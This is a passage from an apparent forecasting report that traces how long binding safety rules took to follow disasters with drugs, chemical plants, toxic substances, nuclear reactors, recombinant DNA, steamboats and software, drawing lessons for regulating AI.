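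This is a level 1 standard because the company wrote its own specification and the law punished departures from it. From 1906, vaccines in the United States had to come from licensed laboratories, but cough syrup could legally contain poison. In 1910, for example, a strict safety law therefore covered some medicines but not others.

The 1906 Act soon proved weaker than its supporters had hoped. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that its labelling rules covered a medicine's contents but not the seller's claims about what it would cure. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned curative claims that were "false and fraudulent". Because a claim had to be fraudulent as well as false, prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. The maker of Banbar, a worthless treatment for diabetes, was tried under the amendment and acquitted.

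### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Franklin Roosevelt's permission to replace the 1906 Act. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill on June 12 and later admitted that he had not finished reading it. Congress took its last vote five years and one day after he introduced it, according to *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* by Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the original bill.

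The bill had powerful opponents and drew little public attention. Drug makers attacked it at once, and many newspapers and magazines depended on advertising that it seemed to threaten. By Cavers's count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Congress spent much of the time arguing about which agency should police advertising. In June 1936 the House rejected, by 190 votes to 70, a compromise that would have given part of the job to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Senate passed the bill again in March 1937, but the House took no action on it that year.

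Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections, sold as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and began shipping it in early September.

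On October 11 doctors in Tulsa reported several deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. The FDA heard three days later and assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the rest of the drug. They questioned 200 salesmen and checked 20,000 sales slips at one establishment. One woman said she had destroyed her bottle, but an inspector found it unbroken in the alley where she had thrown it. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

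Selling an untested poison as medicine was not a crime. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not legally have recovered it, and Ballentine thinks many more people would probably have died.

Estimates of the death toll fall on both sides of this forecast's threshold of 100. Cavers, writing soon afterwards, gives at least 73 and perhaps more than 90. A later medical history, *Elixirs, diluents*, gives 105, and Lehnhard gives 107. The deaths count as a single event here because one faulty formula caused them all, although one could argue otherwise, since they happened in 15 states over about two months. The same choice will matter for AI because a flawed model could do harm in many places at once.

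Watkins's mistake changed the text of the law. Earlier versions of Copeland's bill would have banned drugs that were dangerous when used as directed, but the government would have learned of the danger only after people had taken them. Cavers thinks the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had already passed one of those versions. After the disaster, Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs, and a fuller House version of that bill became part of the main one. The Act that Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938 required manufacturers to submit reports of safety tests before selling a new drug. They could start selling it after 60 days unless the government objected, and the government could extend that period to 180 days. Drugs already on the market were exempt.

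The disaster therefore turned a level 2 bill into a level 3 law. It is less clear whether it also got the law passed. *Part II* of the FDA's official history credits the public outcry with driving the bill through Congress, and Lehnhard's account is similar. Cavers writes that "there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed". He admits to being biased, but events in the last few months before the law passed support him. On June 1, 1938, more than seven months after the deaths, the House still approved a provision, sought by apple growers, that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts suspend a regulation nationwide. Negotiators from the two houses then weakened it. The disaster had not much intimidated lobbyists who could still win that vote. Some food and drug law would probably have passed within a few years anyway, but very likely without the requirement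 to test new drugs before sale.

### Thalidomide, 1962

The next major drug law also began as a stalled bill. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought patients were paying too much and advertisements misled them. In April 1962, President Kennedy described the resulting bill, S. 1552, as the product of 28 months of investigation (Kennedy, 1962, *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing*). The bill still lacked enough support in the Senate to pass.

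The German company Chemie Grünenthal was selling thalidomide by the end of 1957. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article about an American heart specialist who investigated the drug, describes it as the most popular sleeping pill in Europe. The company also promoted it for morning sickness. If a woman takes it between about the 35th and 49th days of pregnancy, it stops the baby's arms and legs from forming. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* dates the first isolated case to 1956 and counts about 3,000 malformations reported over the next five years. Doctors suspected a genetic disorder, pollution and nuclear tests before Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, identified the drug as the cause in November 1961.

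The United States escaped most of this because of the 1938 Act. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide because the company's evidence of safety was mostly anecdotal. But the Act put few limits on drugs in trials. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, the American licensee had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, and 17 reported having babies with deformities.

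Kefauver took the story to the press in July 1962 to revive his bill. In August, Kennedy sent the committee amendments to strengthen the bill (*Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 1962). Both houses passed it unanimously on October 2, and Kennedy signed it eight days later. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law to "the national shock over the thalidomide disaster" rather than to Kefauver's three years of work.

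*Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that Kefauver's bill had lost most of its provisions on price competition by the time it became law. The final text included controls that the FDA had drafted to prevent another thalidomide. Companies now had to test a drug on animals before giving it to people, and doctors running trials had to obtain their patients' informed consent. The FDA had to approve a new drug before it went on sale, whereas previously a company could start selling a drug if 60 days passed without an objection. Manufacturers also had to prove that a new drug worked.

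The proof-of-efficacy requirement, the best known part of the 1962 law, had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative that Kelsey had stopped on safety grounds alone. Reformers wanted proof of efficacy because the 1938 Act let companies sell safe but useless drugs, though Lehnhard notes that for grave diseases the FDA already weighed a drug's benefits against its dangers. The disaster led Congress to pass requirements that would not have prevented it, even though most of the victims lived abroad.

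### How standards tightened

Weak drug laws took decades to strengthen. It took 32 years to move from the labeling rules of 1906 to the safety tests of 1938, and another 24 before new drugs needed explicit approval instead of receiving it automatically. The 1938 Act did less for drugs already on the market. The 1962 amendments only partly closed this gap, by ordering a review of whether drugs introduced since 1938 worked, and the FDA was still doing that review in 1973. A company selling an old product under an old rule can therefore keep an advantage long after the law has changed.

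The famous drug laws followed disasters. According to another page of the FDA's history, 1938 was neither the first nor the last time Congress sent a president a public health bill "only after a therapeutic disaster". But Lehnhard's history covers more than a dozen amendments between 1938 and 1972, and most did not follow a disaster. In December 1941 Congress required the FDA to test every batch of insulin before sale. In July 1945 it did the same for penicillin, setting a level 3 standard shortly before, by Lehnhard's account, the drug was due to reach civilians.

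Penicillin had advantages that few new technologies share. Its main buyer was the military, and the FDA had been testing batches for the armed forces since 1943, so Congress only had to extend a working system to a second group of patients. Still, the case suggests that the first law in a field is the hardest to get without a disaster. Once an agency has staff, laboratories and a legal framework, legislators can add a product to its list with much less opposition. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI models before release, would first need to create most of that infrastructure.

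### Seveso and Bhopal

Chemical plants kill people more as airliners do than as medicines do, since one accident can harm thousands who never chose to deal with the company. On July 10, 1976, a runaway reaction at the ICMESA plant in Meda, north of Milan, released a cloud containing TCDD, an extremely toxic dioxin. Most of it drifted over the neighbouring town of Seveso. *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026) lists increased production rates and poor management of procedures among the causes. The cloud exposed thousands of people and forced many residents out of their homes, but it killed nobody at the time. Europe's best known chemical accident therefore did not meet this forecast's lowest threshold for a major incident on the day it happened.

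European governments took almost six years to respond with a common law. The European Commission's proposal appeared in the official journal in August 1979, and the Council of the European Communities adopted *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982) on June 24, 1982. It required manufacturers to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and to prove to inspectors, on request, that they had identified their hazards. The operators of the most dangerous sites had to give the authorities details of their substances, processes and emergency plans. People living nearby had a right to know what to do in an accident. The directive belongs at level 2 because the duty to prevent accidents went beyond disclosure, although it left the choice of equipment and methods largely to the company.

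The directive came six years after the accident partly because ten governments had to agree on it. Its preamble mentions national rules that already existed or were in preparation, and gives as one reason for acting that differences between them could distort competition. Some countries may therefore have protected people earlier than the directive's date implies, while others did so later. Governments had until January 1984 to change their national laws, and existing plants had until July 1989, thirteen years after the accident, to supply the full safety information.

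Later accidents led to stricter versions of the directive. Umweltbundesamt (2019), the German environment agency, lists Bhopal, Toulouse and Enschede among the disasters behind the changes. According to Porter's guide to the second directive, it was adopted on December 9, 1996, and industry's obligations began in February 1999. A third followed in July 2012. The gaps between versions were 14 and 16 years, shorter than those between the American drug laws but long enough for a generation of plants to open under the old rules.

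The 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, was far worse than Seveso. On the night of December 2, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a pesticide plant there. OSHA (1992), the US workplace safety agency, put the deaths at more than 2,000. The Environmental Protection Agency's *More on EPCRA* says that thousands died that night and thousands more later from their exposure. OSHA immediately began investigating American companies that made or used the same chemical. In 1985, a similar leak at a plant in West Virginia sent about a hundred people to the hospital.

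Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, 22 months after Bhopal. The Act required companies to tell local planners and the public which dangerous chemicals they held and released. It is a level 1 standard. It did not require anyone to run a plant more safely, although a company that has to publish its emissions has a reason to reduce them.

Rules on how to run a plant took much longer. OSHA proposed a process-safety standard in 1990. About four months later, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management*, amendments to the Clean Air Act required the agency to issue one. The final rule came out in February 1992, more than seven years after Bhopal. The EPA's companion rule, which protects people outside the plant, followed in 1996. Bhopal alone doesn't explain either rule, because an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, had killed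 23 workers in October 1989. Without those American deaths, Bhopal might have led only to the disclosure law.

The three American measures applied to the same industry and faced many of the same opponents, so they make a fairer comparison than cars and aircraft. The level 1 law took 22 months, while the two level 2 rules took seven and about eleven and a half years. The level 2 rules took longer partly because an agency can list dangerous chemicals faster than it can work out how every kind of plant should handle them. Anyone who uses Bhopal as evidence for a fast response in a forecast has to specify which of these responses they mean.

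### Harm that takes decades

Thalidomide was on sale for about four years before anyone connected it with birth defects. Some industrial chemicals have gone about 40 years without a national limit, and in a few cases people had evidence of harm for most of that time.

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are oily liquids that resist heat, which made them useful in electrical equipment. American production began in 1929, and within a few years workers who made them were developing severe skin disease. In 1968 more than a thousand people in western Japan fell ill after eating rice oil contaminated with PCBs. Three years later the Nixon administration proposed a general law on toxic chemicals, and Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in October 1976. The act singled out PCBs and ordered an end to their manufacture, 47 years after American production began. The bill took about as long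 to pass as Copeland's.

For other chemicals the 1976 Act was much weaker. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new one, and could go ahead if the agency did nothing. Congress had written the same automatic approval into the 1938 drug law and removed it in 1962, but did not remove it for chemicals until 2016. The Act also left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without a safety review. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to show an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. It restricted only a handful in forty years.

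Asbestos shows how slowly laws can follow slow harms. Factory inspectors and doctors had known since the early twentieth century that the dust damaged workers' lungs. Britain regulated dust in asbestos factories in 1931, and the United States set its first national workplace limit in 1971. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products. Scientists agreed by then that asbestos caused cancer, but a federal appeals court struck down most of the rule in 1991 because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. The EPA did not try again until after Congress changed the law in 2016. In March 2024, 35 years after the first rule, it banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still being imported, with phase-outs of up to twelve years for some uses.

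Limits on PFAS, a large family of chemicals used in non-stick pans, firefighting foam and waterproof clothing, have taken even longer. Companies have sold PFAS since the late 1940s, but the EPA did not set the first national limits on them in drinking water until April 2024. These included four parts per trillion for each of the two best studied, PFOA and PFOS. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would keep those two limits but delay the compliance deadline from 2029 to 2031, and that it intended to drop the limits on several related chemicals. PFAS are close to being a censored case, because federal limits exist but, as of 2026, no water utility has to meet them.

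Regulators have acted sooner on some other slow harms. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans from about 1930, damage the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. Chemists predicted the damage in 1974, and the United States banned most spray cans containing CFCs in 1978. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that people have used to argue for regulation, connects the discovery with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out CFCs. That two-year delay was as short as the delay after many explosions. The discovery gave people a date and a picture for a gradual process, and negotiators had already begun work on ozone.

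The other exception is food. In 1950 the House set up a committee under James Delaney of New York to investigate chemicals in food. It recommended that companies test such chemicals before use. By Lehnhard's account, the committee's work did much to shape the pesticide law of 1954 and the food additives law of 1958. A clause in the 1958 law banned any additive known to cause cancer in people or animals. No single poisoning prompted the law, and Congress took about eight years to pass it, which is quick for a cancer risk.

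### Short waits and long ones

| Danger | First sale | Trigger event | Binding rule | Lag from first sale | Lag from trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated antitoxin | Early 1890s | St. Louis deaths, 1901 | Licences, 1902 | About 10 years | 8 months |
| Untested medicines | Before 1800 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Safety tests, 1938 | Over a century | 8 months |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | Link to birth defects, 1961 | Stricter approval, 1962 | 5 years | 11 months |
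| Chemical plants, Europe | 19th century | Seveso, 1976 | Directive, 1982 | About a century | 6 years |
| Chemical plants, US | 19th century | Bhopal, 1984 | Disclosure, 1986 | About a century | 22 months |
| PCBs | 1929 | None agreed | Ban, 1976 | 47 years | – |
| Asbestos, US | 1870s | None agreed | Workplace limit, 1971 | About a century | – |
| PFAS in water, US | Late 1940s | None agreed | Limits, 2024 | About 75 years | – |

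The lag from first sale is longer than the lag from the trigger in every row that has both, usually by a factor of five or more. The first-sale lag is less exact because it depends on how broadly one defines the product. Elixir Sulfanilamide first went on sale only nine months before the 1938 Act passed, but people had been selling untested remedies for centuries. For a technology such as AI, counting from the first product of its kind rather than from the latest version could change the lag by decades.

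The short lags in the last column leave out earlier scandals that led to no law. In 1937 the head of the FDA, Walter Campbell, reminded the public that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had killed and blinded people for years and was still doing so. He also listed liver damage from cinchophen, a painkiller, and poisonings from radium preparations. All of these products were legal. Counting from the first dinitrophenol death would give a lag of years instead of eight months. The Elixir may have had more effect because so many of the dead were children whose doctors could identify it as the cause.

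Doctors could identify the Elixir as the cause because its victims fell ill and died within about three weeks. Thalidomide's injuries appeared months after the dose, and it took four years to find the cause even though the malformations were rare and visible at birth. Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after exposure, by which time the worker may have had several employers. Harm from PFAS may be even harder to trace, since almost everyone has some in their blood and there are few unexposed people to compare with. Delay also lets more factories, jobs and products come to depend on the chemical, as Collingridge would have predicted. A harm that builds up gradually seldom produces a trigger event, which is why the last three rows have none.

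Besides the delay in harm, stronger opposition could account for some of the difference, because PCBs and asbestos were valuable to large industries, while the Elixir was a minor product of one firm. The rules of proof also mattered. The food additives law accepted cancer in animals as grounds for a ban and made companies show that a new additive was safe. The 1976 Act made the government prove its case against each existing chemical, which nearly exempted any chemical whose disease takes thirty years to appear. That burden contributed more to the EPA's failure with asbestos than any doubt about the disease did.

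## Technologies that were regulated first, and technologies that stayed unregulated

Cars, aircraft, medicines and chemicals are the usual examples partly because disasters in those industries led to famous laws, so a forecast based only on them would be biased. Congress required a licence for nuclear reactors before any company operated one, and biologists restricted their own work on recombinant DNA before it had made anyone ill. But exploding steamboat boilers killed Americans for decades before Congress passed an effective law, and software companies sold insecure products for more than half a century with no general legal duty to secure them.

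### Nuclear power: a licence before the first plant

The US government owned nuclear technology before regulating it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history, "created a virtual Government monopoly". No private company could use atomic energy commercially. By 1954 officials feared that countries short of energy would side with the Soviet Union if it built civilian reactors first, so they opened the field to private companies.

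President Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act, *Public Law 703* (1954), on August 30, 1954. The first section of its licensing chapter, which Casemine's *42 U.S.C. § 2131* reproduces as later amended, makes it illegal to build, possess, import or export a reactor without a licence from the Commission. This is a level 3 standard. *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1985) dates the groundbreaking for the country's first full-scale civilian plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, to September 6, one week after the signing. The plant did not supply electricity until December 1957.

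State ownership made it much easier to require licences for nuclear reactors from the start. A legislature that wants companies to ask permission usually has to take away a freedom they already have. Companies had no such freedom in 1954, and the law that allowed them into the nuclear business also required them to apply for licences. Few firms could afford a reactor, and the government built and owned the one at Shippingport, which a local utility operated.

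Legislators also didn't need a reactor accident to convince them of the danger, because they had seen what the bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Laboratory accidents at Los Alamos had also killed two physicists, Harry Daghlian in 1945 and Louis Slotin in 1946. Nuclear power is therefore a standards-first case only if civilian reactors count as a separate technology from weapons. If they do, standards clearly came first, because no one died in an American reactor accident until January 1961, when an experimental Army reactor in Idaho killed its three operators.

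The licence requirement was binding on private owners, but according to the NRC's *History*, the 1954 act gave the AEC the job of both encouraging nuclear power and keeping it safe. In 1956 the AEC allowed construction of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers had said they lacked the information to be sure it would not endanger the public. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but no one was injured. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974, and the NRC took over regulation the next year, before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

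### Recombinant DNA: scientists restrict themselves

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed a fairly easy way to do this kind of work, so many other laboratories could soon try it.

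In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Scientists seem to have observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards that grew stricter with the risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Lawyers at the meeting helped bring about the agreement by warning the scientists that they could be sued if a laboratory worker fell ill.

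The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines on June 23, 1976. An institution that broke them could lose its grants, but a company that took no federal money could ignore them. Like the 1964 law on cars bought by the government, the guidelines were therefore not a binding safety standard.

In 1976 the gap hardly mattered, because most American laboratories that could do the work depended on federal grants. In 1977 members of Congress introduced bills to close it by binding everyone, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. By then researchers had begun to think the risks were smaller than they had feared, and the NIH soon relaxed its rules. But the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines compulsory for all its laboratories in 1977, and Britain required every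 laboratory to notify the authorities from 1978.

The first medicine made with recombinant DNA, human insulin, needed FDA approval and got it in October 1982. A level 3 standard therefore applied before the first sale, but it came from drug laws that Congress had passed in 1938 and 1962, before recombinant DNA technology existed. A new technology can face a strict standard from the start if companies sell it as a kind of product that the law already covers.

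Nobody knows whether the guidelines prevented a disaster, because the danger may never have been large. It is also unclear when genetic engineering first killed someone. In 1989 a contaminated food supplement made with engineered bacteria killed more than thirty Americans, but investigators never determined whether the engineering was to blame. The first undisputed case is probably Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who died in 1999 after doctors gave him a modified virus in a gene therapy trial.

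### The red flag: an early rule that did not last

Britain had a binding standard for cars about twenty years before the first petrol cars appeared. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a crew of three and a person walking at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the law for steam engines of twelve to fourteen tons, which had already caused fatal accidents, but it also applied to the much lighter petrol cars.

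*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, recounts how railway companies and the horse-drawn carriage trade lobbied for strict limits on competing self-propelled road vehicles. Car makers and their allies eventually persuaded Parliament, which exempted light vehicles from the restrictions in August 1896. Three days after the act received royal assent, a car in London struck and killed Bridget Driscoll, the first pedestrian known to have died that way in Britain.

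For petrol cars, the standard came before the first death, but by then it was already being abandoned. Critics have long blamed the 1865 act for Britain's late start in car making. Whether or not they are right, an early rule that stops an industry from growing will face opposition as soon as the product improves. New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on unreasonably dangerous models in about three months.

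### Steamboats: forty-five years to a law that worked

Robert Fulton began commercial steamboat service on the Hudson River in 1807. Steamboats multiplied, and their boilers often exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an earlier historian's estimate that the explosions killed 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Congress repeatedly debated the problem after disasters.

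| Disaster | Deaths | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| *Aetna*, 1824 | 13 | Considered an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers; the bill died |
| *Helen McGregor*, 1830 | About 60 | Paid for research; an inspection bill failed in 1832 |
| *Moselle*, April 1838 | About 150 | Passed a weak inspection law that July |
| *Henry Clay*, July 1852 | At least 70 | Passed a strict inspection law 33 days later |
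| *Sultana*, 1865 | More than 1,700 | Put inspectors under a central service in 1871 |

As with cars and medicines, the trigger events came late in the legislative process. The Senate had already passed a bill when the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, and the explosion prompted the House to act. The 1852 act prescribed boiler materials, tests and lifeboats in such detail that much of it must have been written before the *Henry Clay* burned.

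Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and several other states copied it. These laws applied only to travel within one state, and Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls them "virtually ineffective". Congress was slow partly because many Democrats thought federal rules would violate property rights. Many people also blamed the boats' engineers, whom they accused of drunkenness and negligence, much as later generations blamed drivers for car crashes. And few people knew why boilers failed. One popular theory held that the water inside turned into hydrogen and exploded. Federally funded researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved it in the 1830s, partly by blowing up boilers in a quarry, but the institute printed only 500 copies of the report.

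The 1838 act required regular inspection of every boiler but did not specify what inspectors should look for. Their only pay was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they inspected. Since a boat needed a certificate to operate, the act was nominally a level 3 standard. The 1852 act made inspectors fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working level, which exposed weak metal safely. It also required licences for pilots and engineers. Many owners on the western rivers wanted a new system, partly because they were tired of paying for inspections themselves.

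To measure what the laws achieved, Langlois and colleagues fitted a model to explosions on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860:

log(explosions per million person-miles) = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × log(age of boats) + *d* × log(people per boat) + *e* × *R*,

where *R* is 1 from 1853 onwards and 0 before. They estimate *e* at −1.049. Because e^−1.049 is about 0.35, explosions after the 1852 act were about 65% rarer than the model would otherwise predict. When they tried the same thing with the 1838 act, they found no significant effect. They also moved the supposed date of the second law back to 1850 and 1848, and the effect disappeared, as it should if the law caused it.

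The result is decent evidence that a precise test worked where a vague inspection had not. It isn't conclusive, because there are only eight years of data after the act and other improvements arrived at about the same time. One was the "doctor" pump, which kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened.

Langlois and colleagues stress that boats were becoming safer before either law. The death rate from explosions fell by two thirds, from 0.47 per million person-miles in 1838 to 0.16 in 1850. But traffic almost tripled over the same period, so the number of deaths fell only from about 280 to about 260 (the paper's rates multiplied by its mileage), and newspapers reported that number rather than the rate.

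The law-review article draws its main lesson for AI from the 1838 act. It compares the act's vagueness with that of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that left many technical details to a state agency and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It recommends precise rules, a central regulator with expert staff, and control over how people use AI as well as how companies build it. The advice on precision is harder to follow than it sounds. Congress could prescribe a pressure test because engineers knew how to measure a boiler's strength, but the precise speed limits of 1865 were obsolete within a generation.

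### Software: harm without a general duty

The mass market for software can reasonably be dated to 1969, when IBM began to price software separately from its computers. In November 1988, a graduate student's program spread out of control and disabled thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. In June 2017, Russian military hackers launched the NotPetya attack through a Ukrainian accounting program, and the White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. That exceeds this forecast's threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, yet in most countries a company could still sell software with many known security flaws.

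Deaths from cyberattacks are much harder to find. In 2020 a woman in Germany died after ransomware forced a Düsseldorf hospital to turn her ambulance away, but prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway. The lack of clear victims is one likely reason regulation took so long. Another is that the public blames the criminal or foreign government behind an attack instead of the company that left its software vulnerable. Software licences also usually disclaim the company's responsibility.

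Regulators of cars, aircraft and medical devices set security requirements for the software inside them. California has required "reasonable" security in internet-connected devices since 2020, and Britain banned easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices in 2024. But the recitals of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) note that before the Act, the EU had no general rules on the security of digital products.

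The act changes that in stages. It entered into force in December 2024, but its first duty for manufacturers began on September 11, 2026. They must now send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. From December 11, 2027, products they put on the EU market must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities and come with secure settings, and manufacturers must fix flaws without delay. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and national authorities will be able to pull products from sale (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

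In December 2026, therefore, a company in the EU has to report attacks on its insecure software but may still sell it. Reporting is a level 1 duty, and level 2 starts in December 2027. Most manufacturers will assess their own products, while independent bodies will check riskier ones such as firewalls. Products already on the market in December 2027 will be exempt from the security requirements unless the maker substantially modifies them, much as old drugs were exempt from the safety tests of 1938. The start date could also slip, since German industry has asked for a postponement, arguing that the supporting technical standards are not ready. The European Commission announced the first of these standards only on November 18, 2026, in *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

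If the date holds, a general level 2 standard will arrive 58 years after first commercial use and 39 years after the 1988 incident. The United States has no equivalent law, so American software is still a censored case.

### Conditions to check

The table below lists several conditions that nuclear power and recombinant DNA met and that steamboats and software did not. A forecaster can look up whether AI meets each one.

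| Condition | Nuclear power, 1954 | Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Steamboats, 1838 | Software, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government owns or pays for something developers cannot work without | Yes, the technology and its fuel | Yes, research grants | No | No |
| The leading developers could all meet in one room | Yes | Nearly | No, hundreds of small owners | No |
| Experts in the field have publicly named specific dangers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
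| Private companies do not yet earn much from it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A government body with expert staff already oversees it | Yes, the AEC | Yes, the NIH | No | No |

Expert warnings are not enough to get a technology regulated before a major incident. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, described the main weaknesses of shared computers at a public conference in 1967, two decades before the first large incident. The biologists' warning probably worked because they could stop their own experiments and because one agency paid for most of their research.

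The table has only two successes, and both met all five conditions, so it cannot show which condition mattered most. Earlier cases help a little. Penicillin already had a government buyer and an expert regulator when its testing law passed. Aviation had no expert regulator in 1926, and the government did not own the airlines, but it was an important customer for air mail and there was little private revenue to protect. Government leverage and a small private market therefore look like the strongest candidates, though they may work only together. The Pentagon, for example, was once among the most important buyers of computers, and in 1983 it published detailed security criteria for the systems it bought. By then companies were selling millions of personal computers to offices and households, and they could ignore the criteria without losing those customers.

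## How an accident becomes law, and why many do not

The explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* led to no inspection law, and dinitrophenol stayed legal for years after it began killing patients. Elixir Sulfanilamide, which reached patients when Congress already had a draft law, soon led to a statute. For an accident to produce a binding rule, six things have to happen:

1. The public and politicians pay attention.
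2. They settle on a cause that a rule could address.
3. Someone has a proposal ready.
4. A government body has the power to act on the proposal.
5. That body votes for it.
6. The rule takes effect.

The order can vary, and steps 3 and 4 often come years before the accident. If any of the six steps is missing, the accident usually changes nothing.

### Attention

The standard account of this process comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on health and transport in Washington, and came to think of policymaking as three largely independent streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that people want the government to fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and argue about them, often for years and with no particular accident in mind.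 The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. In a 2024 guide to the theory, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a policy window as an often brief chance to join the three streams.

An accident, a new government or a change in the national mood can open a policy window, according to a summary of Kingdon by Commons Library, a website for campaigners. Windows close when the crisis passes, when a key person leaves, when no single proposal emerges, or when people think the problem is fixed. A weak law can therefore do harm by giving people that impression. Congress passed a vague steamboat act in 1838 and took another fourteen years to pass one that worked, although boilers kept exploding.

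Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) say that most policy windows close unused because attention moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch. This is plausible but hard to check, since nobody keeps a list of windows that led to nothing. Kingdon's theory is also better at explaining why a law passed than at predicting which accident will lead to one.

Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Such disasters are *focusing events*, sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for a solution. Birkland modelled policymakers' attention to a disaster as depending on its news coverage, its damage and deaths, its scope, how many groups mobilised to discuss it, and their attitudes to existing policy.

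The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, which Birkland attributes in lecture slides to there being more politics in earthquakes. The difference appears in congressional testimony, where witnesses who discussed a specific earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief, but those who discussed earthquakes in general talked mainly about the federal programme for reducing earthquake hazards. For hurricanes, witnesses talked mainly about relief in both cases. Seismologists and engineers had a prevention programme to promote between disasters, and no comparable group of experts existed for hurricanes. A disaster can evidently get a great deal of attention and lead only to help for its victims.

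Oil spills and nuclear accidents differ in how visible the damage is. Congress had argued for about fifteen years over who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on March 24, 1989. Television showed oil-covered birds and beaches, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979, but there was little visible damage. About 140,000 people left the area, so the accident got attention. But opponents of nuclear power saw a narrow escape, while supporters pointed out that the containment building had held.

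Even agreement that something must be done is not enough to produce a law. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes getting an issue onto the agenda from adopting a policy, which requires one idea to prevail over the alternatives.

### Four warnings and the treaties that did or did not follow

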